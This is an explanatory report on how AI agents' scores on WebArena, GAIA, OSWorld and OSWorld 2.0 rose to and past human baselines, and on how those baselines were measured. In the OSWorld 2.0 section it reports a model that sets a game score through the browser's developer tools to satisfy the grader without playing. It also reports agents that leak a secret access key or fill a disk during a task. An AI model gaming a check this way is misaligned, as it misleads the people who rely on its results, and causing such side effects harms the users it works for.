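# How fast AI agents have closed the gap to human scores on agent benchmarks

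## What agent benchmarks test and how the human scores were obtained

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of computer tasks, each with an automatic check, that researchers use to measure how often an AI system can finish multi-step work without help. Three examples are WebArena (July 2023), GAIA (November 2023) and OSWorld (April 2024). The teams that built them also gave the tasks to people, who completed 72 to 92% of them, while the best AI systems at launch completed 12 to 15%. Developers have since reported scores at or above the human figure on all three. How to interpret those scores depends on what the tasks require and which people were tested.

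### One task from start to verdict

In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites one of the benchmark's easier tasks: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The task runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with Ubuntu Linux installed. A configuration file restores the machine to a saved state and opens a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, chose such half-way starting points because people often want help in the middle of their work.

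An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools, a browser or a computer to finish a task. The model only takes in text and images and produces text, so software called a scaffold connects it to the machine. The scaffold gives the model a prompt describing the set-up, passes on the state of the screen and sends the model's commands to the mouse and keyboard. In the original experiments, the model received a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text list of on-screen elements such as buttons and menus, which screen readers also use), or both, along with its three most recent observations and actions. It returned a line or two of Python code for an action such as a click at given coordinates or a key combination. The machine ran the code, the scaffold sent back the new screen, and the cycle repeated.

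One way to do the slides task is to click the second-to-last thumbnail in the side panel, Shift-click the last one, then copy and paste. This is easy for anyone who has used a slide program, but early agents struggled with this kind of clicking. Among 550 failed runs that Xie and colleagues sampled, more than three quarters contained inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had made a sound plan. The instruction is also slightly ambiguous, since the two copies could follow both originals as a pair or each sit next to its own original.

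The cycle ends when the model marks the task as done or infeasible, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take on one task (15 in the original experiments). OSWorld's grader, the program or rule that decides whether a run completed its task, then checks only the state in which the agent left the machine. For Impress tasks, it mainly examines the resulting presentation file, either comparing it with a reference copy or checking particular properties. An agent that duplicated the slides with a Python script instead of using the menus would therefore pass if the file was correct.

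A pass normally earns 1 and a failure 0, though some OSWorld tasks allow partial credit. The success rate is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that the grader marks as completed. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so passing the slide task adds 0.27 percentage points to the success rate.

### What the three benchmarks ask for

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of these benchmarks. It has working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for software projects, and the administration pages of a web store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline Wikipedia and user manuals. Researchers host all of this on their own computers and can reset it between runs. This avoids the problems of live sites, which can change their content or block automated visitors.

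The 812 tasks were made from 241 templates by filling in their slots in different ways. Some ask for information, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders. Others ask the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site. A few are impossible, and the right answer to those is "N/A". One longer task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map and write the route into a file on GitLab. The grader compares answers with a reference, sometimes using GPT-4 to judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing. For the remaining tasks, it runs small programs that inspect the site itself.

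*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions and no simulated environment. An assistant must answer them with the help of the open web, attached files or whatever tools its developer gives it. Each question has one short correct answer, and the grader checks only for a near-exact match of text or numbers, not how the agent reached it. One question from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, asks how many people were enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne in early 2018, as listed on a US government website; the answer is 90. Level 1 questions (146) generally need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions (245) need roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, while Level 3 questions (75) can need any number of either. The team published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the other 300 answers for a public leaderboard.

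GAIA deliberately departs from benchmarks built on ever harder exams. Its questions are meant to be conceptually simple for people but tedious. They also largely avoid requiring the agent to change anything in the world. On websites, it only has to click and read, not post a comment or book a meeting.

OSWorld lets the agent use the mouse and keyboard freely, and most of its tasks require changing a file, a setting or a program. The 369 tasks run on a desktop with a browser, an email program, office software, a code editor, a media player and an image editor. Of these tasks, 101 involve more than one application and 30 are infeasible by design. The authors, nine of them computer science students, spent about 1,800 hours collecting tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience and writing 134 grading functions. Most tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task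 requires at least six clicks, text entries or key presses, and only 5% of tasks require more than 50.

### How each team tested people

A human baseline is the success rate of the people tested on a benchmark's tasks. WebArena's comes from five computer science graduate students. Zhou and colleagues drew one task from each of 170 templates, and the students completed 78.24% of these tasks in 110 seconds on average. By the paper's counts, the students did not attempt the other 642 of the benchmark's 812 tasks. The percentage matches 133 passes out of 170, which suggests one attempt per task. If so, sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction. The small number of people may matter more. If the five had split the work evenly, each would have done 34 tasks, and one student scoring 20 points below the others would have lowered the overall rate by 4 points.

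The students read guidelines nearly identical to the agents' prompt, with the same advice to answer "N/A" when a task seemed impossible. They recognised every impossible task in their sample.

WebArena has a second human score, ten points higher than the first. When Xie and colleagues tested people on OSWorld, they also gave them 100 WebArena tasks for comparison. These testers passed 88% of the tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. Chance in which tasks were drawn could explain part of the difference, and the rest is presumably due to differences in the testers, their instructions or how their work was judged. An agent that scored 83% would fall between the two human scores.

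Xie and colleagues had people attempt every task in OSWorld itself. The testers were college computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They passed 72.36%, which corresponds to 267 of the 369 tasks. The median time was 112 seconds, but a good number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI attributes many of the long times to people learning unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP.

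These students succeeded on 70 to 75% of tasks in every application category, but their success rate fell sharply on tasks that took them more than three minutes. They passed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and only 50% of the longer ones. These rates imply that 58 of the 102 failures were on the longer tasks. The grouping is partly circular, because a tester who gets stuck also takes longer, but it shows that OSWorld's human baseline is weakest on longer tasks.

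GAIA's 92% human score is the share of correct answers that annotators gave while checking the benchmark's questions, counting only valid questions. Paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote most of the questions with the research team. Two other annotators then answered each question independently, without seeing the original answer. A question counted as valid if both agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had plainly made a mistake. Of 623 draft questions, 68% were valid as written, and the team repaired or removed the rest. The human scores were 94% at Level 1, 92% at Level 2 and 87% at Level 3, with average times of 6.8, 10.5 and 17.7 minutes.

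A draft that both annotators got wrong could not lower the score, because it did not count as valid. Excluding such drafts is reasonable quality control, since a question that two careful people answer differently is probably a bad question, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well people do. Correct answers on valid questions amount to about 63% of all attempts on the 623 drafts (0.68 × 0.92), and an unknown share of the other attempts would also have been right on a fair reading. WebArena and OSWorld also checked and repaired their tasks, but they kept the tasks that testers failed and counted them as failures. The gap between 92% and OSWorld's 72% therefore doesn't measure how much harder OSWorld is for people.

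### What a reader would need to know about the testers

One standard for reporting human baselines is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of AI models on chemistry and biology. Its items on human baselines aren't specific to those subjects and apply equally well to agent benchmarks. Under it, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers also report how the participants performed, how their test differed from the AI's, and the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use.

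| | WebArena | GAIA | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Five | No head count | No head count in the account of the human test |
| Qualifications | Computer science graduate students | US-based annotators, most with a university degree | Computer science students, new to the software |
| Recruitment | No account | Through Surge AI | No account |
| Tasks behind the score | 170 of 812 | Valid questions among 623 drafts | All 369 |
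| Help | Same guidelines as the agents; manuals on the sites | Web search, code and other ordinary tools | No account |
| Time taken | 110 seconds (mean) | 6.8 to 17.7 minutes (mean, by level) | 112 seconds (median) |
| Human baseline | 78.24% | 92% | 72.36% |

None of the three benchmarks would fully meet the standard. WebArena comes closest on the people and OSWorld on the tasks. GAIA gives the most detail about its annotators, reporting their age, gender and education, and the age and gender percentages are consistent with a pool of 23 people. But the same pool wrote and checked questions, so the testers were more practised at this style of question than a typical member of the public.

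The accounts give the least detail about how the human and AI tests differed. In OSWorld's original experiments, agents were limited to 15 actions per task, while Xie and colleagues mention no such limit for people, some of whom worked for a quarter of an hour. They also kept fixing faulty tasks during the human tests, so a few testers may have struggled with versions that no agent was given. None of the three teams says whether testers received a payment or bonus for correct answers, information that would help readers judge how hard the testers tried.

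### Why people fail easy tasks

Computer science students fail more than a quarter of a set of everyday computer tasks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed recordings of their testers and traced half of the failures to ordinary slips, such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time, giving a customer's name without the email address, or leaving part of a product form empty. In the other half, the students made more serious errors and ended up far from the goal.

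No such breakdown exists for OSWorld, but Epoch AI assumes that people failed because of a mix of ambiguous instructions, too little motivation for the harder tasks, and broken tasks. Ambiguity is a plausible cause. One task asks for the first textbox on three slides to be aligned right, centre and left. Epoch AI's two reviewers could not agree whether this instruction was fair, since it might refer to the box or to the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. They noticed that people who knew more about the conventions of slides, images or code found fewer instructions hopelessly unclear. It is therefore hard to tell whether testers new to the software failed because of ambiguity or inexperience.

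The role of motivation is more of a guess, but some tasks are tedious. In one, the tester has to mark multiple-choice English exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet, which takes at least 104 actions. Xie and colleagues saw people often make careless errors in this kind of repetitive work.

These causes matter because readers often take the human baseline for the highest possible score. Half of the human failures on WebArena were slips that a second look would have caught, and the deliberately impossible tasks have a correct answer, which the students found every time. The 78% human score is therefore weak support for the claim in *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent with a memory of past experience, that many of the tasks cannot be done. Epoch AI reasons more cautiously that a human score of 72% means ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld's tasks. The true share could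 be higher, because a tester can guess right on an ambiguous instruction and pass.

If one person failed 28% of the tasks, two people working separately would both fail only about 8% if every task were equally likely to trip a tester, but the full 28% if all the failures came from tasks that nobody can pass. The actual share is somewhere in between, and the OSWorld data can't narrow the range because there appears to have been only one attempt per task. The highest achievable score depends on how many tasks and graders are faulty, not on how well students do.

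Agents can also fail on different tasks than people do. Even in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that agents did better than people on tasks suited to a typed command, such as logging the processor's load for 30 seconds, and worse on simple visual editing. An agent can therefore match the human score of 72% by completing a rather different set of tasks, and it can exceed that score while still failing tasks that nearly every tester completed.

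OSWorld's testers were beginners in the programs they used, so the human baseline doesn't represent expert performance either. Someone who works in spreadsheets or GIMP every day would very likely beat them, especially on the long tasks. WebArena's testers were computer science graduate students, which gave them an advantage over the general public on some tasks. Zhou and colleagues concede, for example, that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add one's changes to a shared software project). A sample of the general public would probably have scored lower than the students' 78%.

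## OSWorld: from 12% to above the human score in 20 months

In April 2024, the best AI system that Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld completed 12.24% of the tasks. Twenty months later, on 11 December 2025, the benchmark's maintainers recorded 72.6% for a system called Agent S3, slightly above the 72.36% that student testers scored. The highest score has since risen to 90.2%. Another company claims to have passed the students two months before Agent S3, but whether it did depends on which results count.

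### How the scores rose

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains OSWorld, repaired many of the tasks in July 2025 and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. The lab announced it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and opened a leaderboard for verified scores, which it produces or checks itself. To get a verified score, a developer gives the lab the agent's code, which the lab runs and publishes. The model can stay private. A "trusted institution" may instead run the test on its own machines and send the lab its monitoring data and a record of every step. Developers report all other scores themselves.

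The leaderboard also separates single models from scaffolded systems. A single model does all the work, through a scaffold that only relays screenshots and actions. A scaffolded system organises one or more models into a workflow. Commonly, a GPT-family model makes the plan and a second model works out where on the screen to click.

The table's verified scores since July 2025 come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official board dated 7 August 2026. Most of the unverified scores come from Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. The October 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*.

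| Date | System | Type | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best system at launch | Single model | 12.24% (run by the benchmark's authors) | |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Single model | | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent (OpenAI) | Single model | | 32.6% |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Single model | 43.9% | |
| 4 August 2025 | CoAct-1 (Salesforce and two universities) | Scaffolded | 60.8% | |
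| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 (Simular) | Scaffolded | 69.9% | |
| October 2025 | OSAgent (AGI, Inc.) | Single model | | 76.3% |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Single model | 62.9% | |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Scaffolded | 72.6% | |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 (Lenovo) | Scaffolded | 74.5% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Single model | | 75.0% |
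| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Single model | 73.1% | |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 (H Company) | Single model | 80.4% | |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Scaffolded | 83.6% | |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Scaffolded | 90.2% | |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Single model | 86.0% | |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Single model | | 86.1% |

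Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model for operating a computer, barely improved on the 12% score from OSWorld's launch. Three months later, OpenAI's first such model more than doubled that score, reaching 32.6% in runs of up to 50 actions. The score OpenAI published at the model's launch used a different step limit. When OSWorld's maintainers reran the model on the repaired tasks in July 2025, again with a 50-step limit, it scored 31.3%.

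In the summer of 2025, scaffolded systems scored far higher than single models. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, beat the best verified single model by 17 points. XLANG Lab still described the benchmark as "far from saturated" at the time, when the best system reached about 84% of the human score. One year later, the best scaffolded system and the best single model were only 4 points apart, and both scored well above the students.

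A verified score can be dated months after the model's release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025 but has a leaderboard entry from July. Verified scores can therefore make progress look later and more sudden than it was.

Developers' own scores have mostly agreed with the verified ones. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, both slightly lower than the board's figures, and Moonshot AI's 63.3% for Kimi K2.5 matches the board exactly. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the board lists at 72.1%, about one task short of the human score. Anthropic reports 78.5% with a revised scaffold, so whether the model beats the human score depends on the software around it.

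### Who passed the human score first

Simular (2025) announced on 16 December 2025 that its Agent S3 was the first agent to surpass the human score. This is correct among verified results, since no earlier entry on the leaderboard scored above 69.9%.

Agent S3 led by only 0.24 points, though, which is less than one task is worth. It made ten attempts at each task and used a selection step to pick one, and its score comes from a single run of the benchmark. In five runs with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and one attempt per task, Agent S3 averaged 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the record-setting version varies by a similar amount, a second run could easily have scored below the students.

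*The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), from a small company called AGI, Inc., made a rival claim of 76.26% as of 23 October 2025, seven weeks before Agent S3's result. That score is 274.52 points out of 360 tasks, but the maintainers allow either the full 369 tasks or 361, leaving out eight that depend on Google Drive. If the nine tasks missing from the full set all counted as failures, the score would be 74.4%, still above the human score.

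A more serious problem is that the agent may have been trained on the tasks used to test it. The company says it used "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks" in training and ran large numbers of practice runs on OSWorld's virtual machines, with task-specific graders supplying the reward. It does not explain how it kept the training tasks separate from those used for the final score. If they overlapped, 76% partly measures how well the agent had learned these particular tasks, which the students had never seen.

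In October 2025 a forum commenter reported seeing the entry on the official board under the name AGI-0, and later added that it had disappeared. The August 2026 copy of the board does not include it. The reason for its removal is unclear, so the removal alone does not show that the result was wrong.

| Which results count | First above 72.36% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any published claim | OSAgent, 76.3% | October 2025 |
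| Verified results | Agent S3, 72.6% | 11 December 2025 |
| Verified results with one attempt per task | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% | 25 February 2026 |
| Verified results from a single model | Kimi K2.6, 73.1%, and Holo3, 80.4% | 20 April 2026 |

Agent S3 has the best claim to being first, because its result is the earliest that someone other than the developer checked. February 2026 is the better date for when an agent matched the students under similar conditions, since the students appear to have had only one attempt at each task. For the models themselves, the date is April. Developers' own figures would put that crossing in October 2025 if OSAgent's 76.3% counts, and otherwise in February or March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, scored 72.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March.

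All of these dates depend on a human score of about 72% from 2024, which the maintainers kept when they repaired the tasks. Many of the repairs made graders accept correct answers they had previously rejected, so a new group of students would probably score somewhat higher on the repaired version. That would mean agents passed the human score later than December 2025. The date is unlikely to be later than July 2026, because the human score would have to rise by almost 18 points to match Intelligence-Indeed Agent's 90.2%.

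### Results since August 2026

No published score has passed 90.2%. The highest developer-reported score on Steel.dev's list of 11 October was still Alibaba's 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, dated 3 August 2026. The newer entries there are lower, such as 82.0% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

One reason for the quiet is that there is little left to gain, since an agent that scores 90.2% fails only about 36 of the 369 tasks. Another is that the largest developers have started to report scores on a different test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, computer use was one of its main selling points, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that the model could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). Astra is not on the October list for the original OSWorld, and the score that trackers list for it comes from the benchmark's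 successor.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its longer tasks

On 26 June 2026, the maintainers released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with 108 new tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues argue that high scores on the original benchmark overstate real progress because its tasks are short and rarely involve more than one or two programs.

The median task in the new benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a typed command) per task. The average for the original OSWorld is about 30.

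In one task, a user asks for help submitting a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to read a guide to find the right account codes, then collect receipts and e-tickets from an email account and match them with charges on a bank statement. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier expense report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting the form.

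To make such tasks repeatable, the team built 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat. A second AI model plays the user and answers questions using only the facts the task's designers gave it. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks after studying tutorials and trying out the software. Two other annotators then worked through each task to check that it was solvable and fairly scored.

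Annotators also timed the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but the main text of the paper gives no human success rate to compare with the original OSWorld's 72.36%, so nobody can say yet whether an agent has reached human level on the new version. Skilled people would presumably make mistakes on a two-hour task with dozens of details to get right, and their success rate might be well under 100%.

### How agents fail on the longer tasks

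In 2024, most failed runs on the original OSWorld included inaccurate mouse clicks. Yuan and colleagues find that agents now fail mostly because they lose track of what the task requires, rather than because they struggle with clicking or coding.

Agents often miss information that arrives late. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading something else, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to keep following the old rules. In a visa application task where the financial evidence is missing, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete form and never asked the user for the documents.

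Agents also lose details from the beginning of a task, which drop out of the model's compressed notes over hundreds of steps. On the reimbursement claim, the agent lost exact amounts and attachments this way before it submitted the form. Agents rarely catch such errors because they check little of their own work. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from or repairing mistakes.

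Some failures come from perception and timing. On a hotel booking page, for example, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. By the time the agent clicks the close button it saw in a screenshot, the button is somewhere else. People deal with this without thinking. Among the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for agents and 44% were hard, by the team's illustrative thresholds.

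Specialised software causes a different kind of error. In one task, the agent must rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a technical design program. Agents produced a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

Success falls steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer tasks. There are only 108 tasks in total, so each group is small and the general decline is more reliable than any one percentage.

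An agent can also complete a task but cause damage that the main score doesn't count. One agent uploaded a code repository as asked but leaked a secret access key with it. Another had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio files, which filled the disk. The team checks a subset of tasks for such side effects and reports them separately.

### Full completion and partial credit

The original OSWorld grades most tasks as pass or fail. Yuan and colleagues considered this too coarse for tasks of an hour or more, because an agent that does nearly everything right would get the same zero as one that does nothing. They divided each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, which the grader checks against the machine's final state. Programs determine most of the score, and AI models determine the remaining 11.5% by judging things like whether an email suits its context.

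The same runs yield two different scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for long tasks, counts a task as fully completed only if its final score is 1, meaning that the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score is the average of all task scores, including those of unfinished tasks.

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives three agents' results on a vaccine-booking task. The agent receives a list of required immunisations, finds a scanned vaccination record, and books the missing doses on a site within limits on price, distance and date. The third hepatitis B dose must come at least 8 weeks after the second. The record shows a third dose only 40 days after the second, so the patient needs another.

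Claude Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked hepatitis B as complete and made three bookings when four were due. It received 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the patient's name from "Jeniffer" to the more common "Jennifer" and received 0. Simular's own agent, Sai, received 1. On a second task, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, all three agents received 1. If these two tasks were the entire benchmark, the scores would be as follows.

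| Agent | Vaccine booking | Dinosaur game | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sai | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

Opus 4.7 gains 20 points from the partial score because it booked some of the appointments. Those bookings may be very useful or of little use to a patient who needs all four doses by a deadline.

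The game has a further twist. Opus 4.7 did not play it. It opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent that number to the server. The grader of the time accepted this, but the current one gives 0 to any run that uses the developer tools. Under the current rule, the same two runs would give Opus 4.7 a full-completion rate of 0% and a partial score of 20%. (Simular picked these examples to advertise its product, and it is one of the benchmark's co-authors.)

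Full completion is a demanding standard, since an agent with an independent 94% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete fewer than a fifth of its tasks. Real failures are less evenly spread. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original paper, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it left unfinished. The same model scores 83.5% on the original OSWorld.

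### From 20.6% to 44.3%

Full-completion scores have roughly doubled since June 2026, although the exact figure is uncertain. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists both measures side by side, and its highest entry is 44.33% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. Snorkel AI, a training-data and evaluation company, supported the benchmark as a research partner. Steel.dev lists developers' own results.

| System | Who ran it and how | Full completion | Partial score |
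|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Research partner | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Developer | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Research partner, lower of two entries | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Developer, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Research partner's list, higher of two entries | 44.3% | 77.7% |
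| GPT-6 Astra | Developer, subset of tasks | Not listed | 72.6% |

Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort appears twice on Snorkel AI's list, once with 44.33% and once with 31.43%. The list includes no explanation for the 13-point difference. The scores may come from different versions of the benchmark, since the maintainers published releases in June and August 2026 with different tasks and grading. The 44.33% cannot come from a single run of all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. It would match 43 completed tasks out of 97, which would mean that some tasks were left out of the count.

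Other evidence favours the lower entry. Anthropic's own partial score for Opus 5 is 70.6%, and OpenAI obtained 70.2% when it ran the model on a subset of the tasks. Both are closer to the lower entry's 68.3% than to the higher entry's 77.7%. A cautious estimate is that the best agents now fully complete between 30 and 45% of the tasks.

There is no sign yet of a later record. ARC Prize's *Results* dates both Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to November 2026. Snorkel AI's site already shows results for them on other benchmarks, but its OSWorld 2.0 list includes neither model.

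The systems can rank differently depending on the measure. Sai has a higher partial-credit score than the lower Opus 5 entry (73.0% against 68.3%) but fully completes fewer tasks (28.3% against 31.4%). In its announcement, Simular calls the 73% a "success rate", which on the original OSWorld mostly means the share of tasks completed in full.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is easy to misread in the same way, especially since Agent S3 had exactly this score when it passed the students on the original benchmark. Astra's figure is a partial score on an offline subset of the August tasks. In principle, Astra could have fully completed anywhere from 0 to 72.6% of them. Systems in the table with partial scores of 67 to 73% fully completed about 28 to 32% of the tasks, so Astra's rate is probably closer to a third than to three quarters.

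Readers who look up the scores can easily miss the distinction between partial scores and full completion. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score and mentions full completion only in the notes. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists only partial scores, while Epoch AI charts full completion. The same set of Claude Opus 4.8 runs therefore scores 54.8% on the first two sites and 20.6% by full completion, the measure Epoch AI uses.

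## GAIA: from 15% to the human score of 92%

Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA's questions to be easy for people and hard for AI. When they published it in November 2023, people had answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser or a calculator) had answered about 15%. Scaffolded systems had passed the human score by April 2026. Single models have scored much lower in the scaffolds that Princeton University researchers use to compare them.

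### What a hard question requires

One published Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The smaller astronaut belonged to one of NASA's astronaut groups. The agent has to find which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and give the surname and the number of minutes. That takes roughly six steps:

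1. Open the archive page for the right date (web browsing).
2. Work out from the photograph or its caption who the smaller astronaut is (image understanding).
3. Find that person's group and list its members (search).
4. Look up each member's total time in space and drop those who never flew (keeping track of a list and a condition).
5. Compare the totals and convert the smallest into minutes (arithmetic, perhaps with code).
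6. Write the answer in the required form (following instructions).

The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes, or just over four days. Anyone with a browser could do each step, but one wrong figure in step 4 can make the final answer wrong, and GAIA gives no partial credit. Under GAIA's standard prompt, agents should leave commas out of numbers unless told otherwise. This question requires a comma, but the published answer has none, so the grader may reject an answer in the requested format.

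Easier questions are tedious too. The annotator who wrote the Level 1 question about the acne trial logged eight steps and eight minutes of work to answer it, all in a web browser.

### What the 15% measured

An agent working alone in 2023 would have scored well below 15%. GPT-4 could not choose its own plugins, so the researchers picked the ones they thought would help with each question. They call the 15% score an "oracle" estimate, and nobody can reproduce it exactly because plugins kept changing or disappearing.

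AutoGPT, a scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, answered 14.4% of Level 1 questions, 0.4% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, or about 5% overall. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and looked for the answer on the first page of results. This worked for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none of the harder ones.

### Scores on the private test set

GAIA has a public validation set, whose answers are published, and a private test set, whose answers are withheld. Recent scores imply that the private set has 301 questions, one more than in the original paper. To enter the official leaderboard, a developer runs its own agent and sends a file of answers to Hugging Face, the AI company that hosts the benchmark. The grader compares this file with the withheld answers.

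The 2024 scores in the table come from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper on a system of cooperating agents. Trase's scores come from *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, a page by Red Cell Partners, which backs the company.

| Date | System | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins (all 466 questions, public and private) | 14.6% | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
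| By April 2024 | FRIDAY, built on GPT-4 | 24.3% | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| April 2024 | MMAC-Copilot | 25.9% | 45.2% | 20.8% | 6.1% |
| September 2024 | Trase | 35.6% | | | |
| 2025, after February | Trase | 66.8% | | | |
| By 16 April 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search (Alibaba Cloud) | 92.4% | | | |
| By 16 April 2026 | openJiuwen-deepagent | 92.4% | | | |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | 93.4% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
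| | People (all 466 questions) | 92% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Scores rose most on the hardest questions, Level 3. In April 2024, MMAC-Copilot correctly answered 3 of the 49 private Level 3 questions, and 26 months later CustomGPT.ai reported answering 44.

CustomGPT.ai's scores for each level come from the company's own report, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), which lists 281 correct answers out of 301. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* shows the same overall score for the entry, dated 3 June 2026, but gives a Level 3 score of 87.8%, or 43 correct answers. That would make the total 280, so the company's Level 3 score fits the overall score better.

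If people kept their success rate at each level, they would correctly answer about 276 of the 301 private questions, about five fewer than CustomGPT.ai's system. Nearly four of those five come from Level 1, about one from Level 3 and none from Level 2.

### When the first system passed 92%

The two systems that scored 92.36% were on the official leaderboard by 16 April 2026, when Steel.dev last updated its list of GAIA scores. They passed the human score of 92% no later than that date, and either could have submitted its answers earlier.

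Neither system can be older than the model it uses. OPS-Agentic-Search uses Claude 4.6, so it dates from February 2026 at the earliest. The other system, openJiuwen-deepagent, uses GPT-5 and could date from any time after August 2025. Agents therefore reached 92% between 21 and 29 months after GAIA's launch. Early 2026 seems most likely, but the models used aren't enough to confirm that.

A score of 92.36% means 278 correct answers out of 301, only about two more than people would give at their measured rates. On a test of this size, the chance selection of questions typically shifts a score by about 1.6 points in either direction. This result is better described as level with the human score than above it, particularly given the weaknesses of GAIA's human baseline.

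Mialon and colleagues call their annotators non-experts and treat their near-perfect score as evidence that the questions need no special knowledge. Alibaba Cloud therefore overstates the comparison when it describes its score of 92.36% as matching human experts.

Hugging Face checks the answers but not how a developer obtained them. Developers have to submit only a question number and an answer for each question, and the record of the agent's reasoning is optional. So the leaderboard can't show how many attempts an agent made at each question or whether a person helped. CustomGPT.ai says that it blocked its system from the benchmark's datasets and submitted no answer until the system had used live tools, but this is the company's own account.

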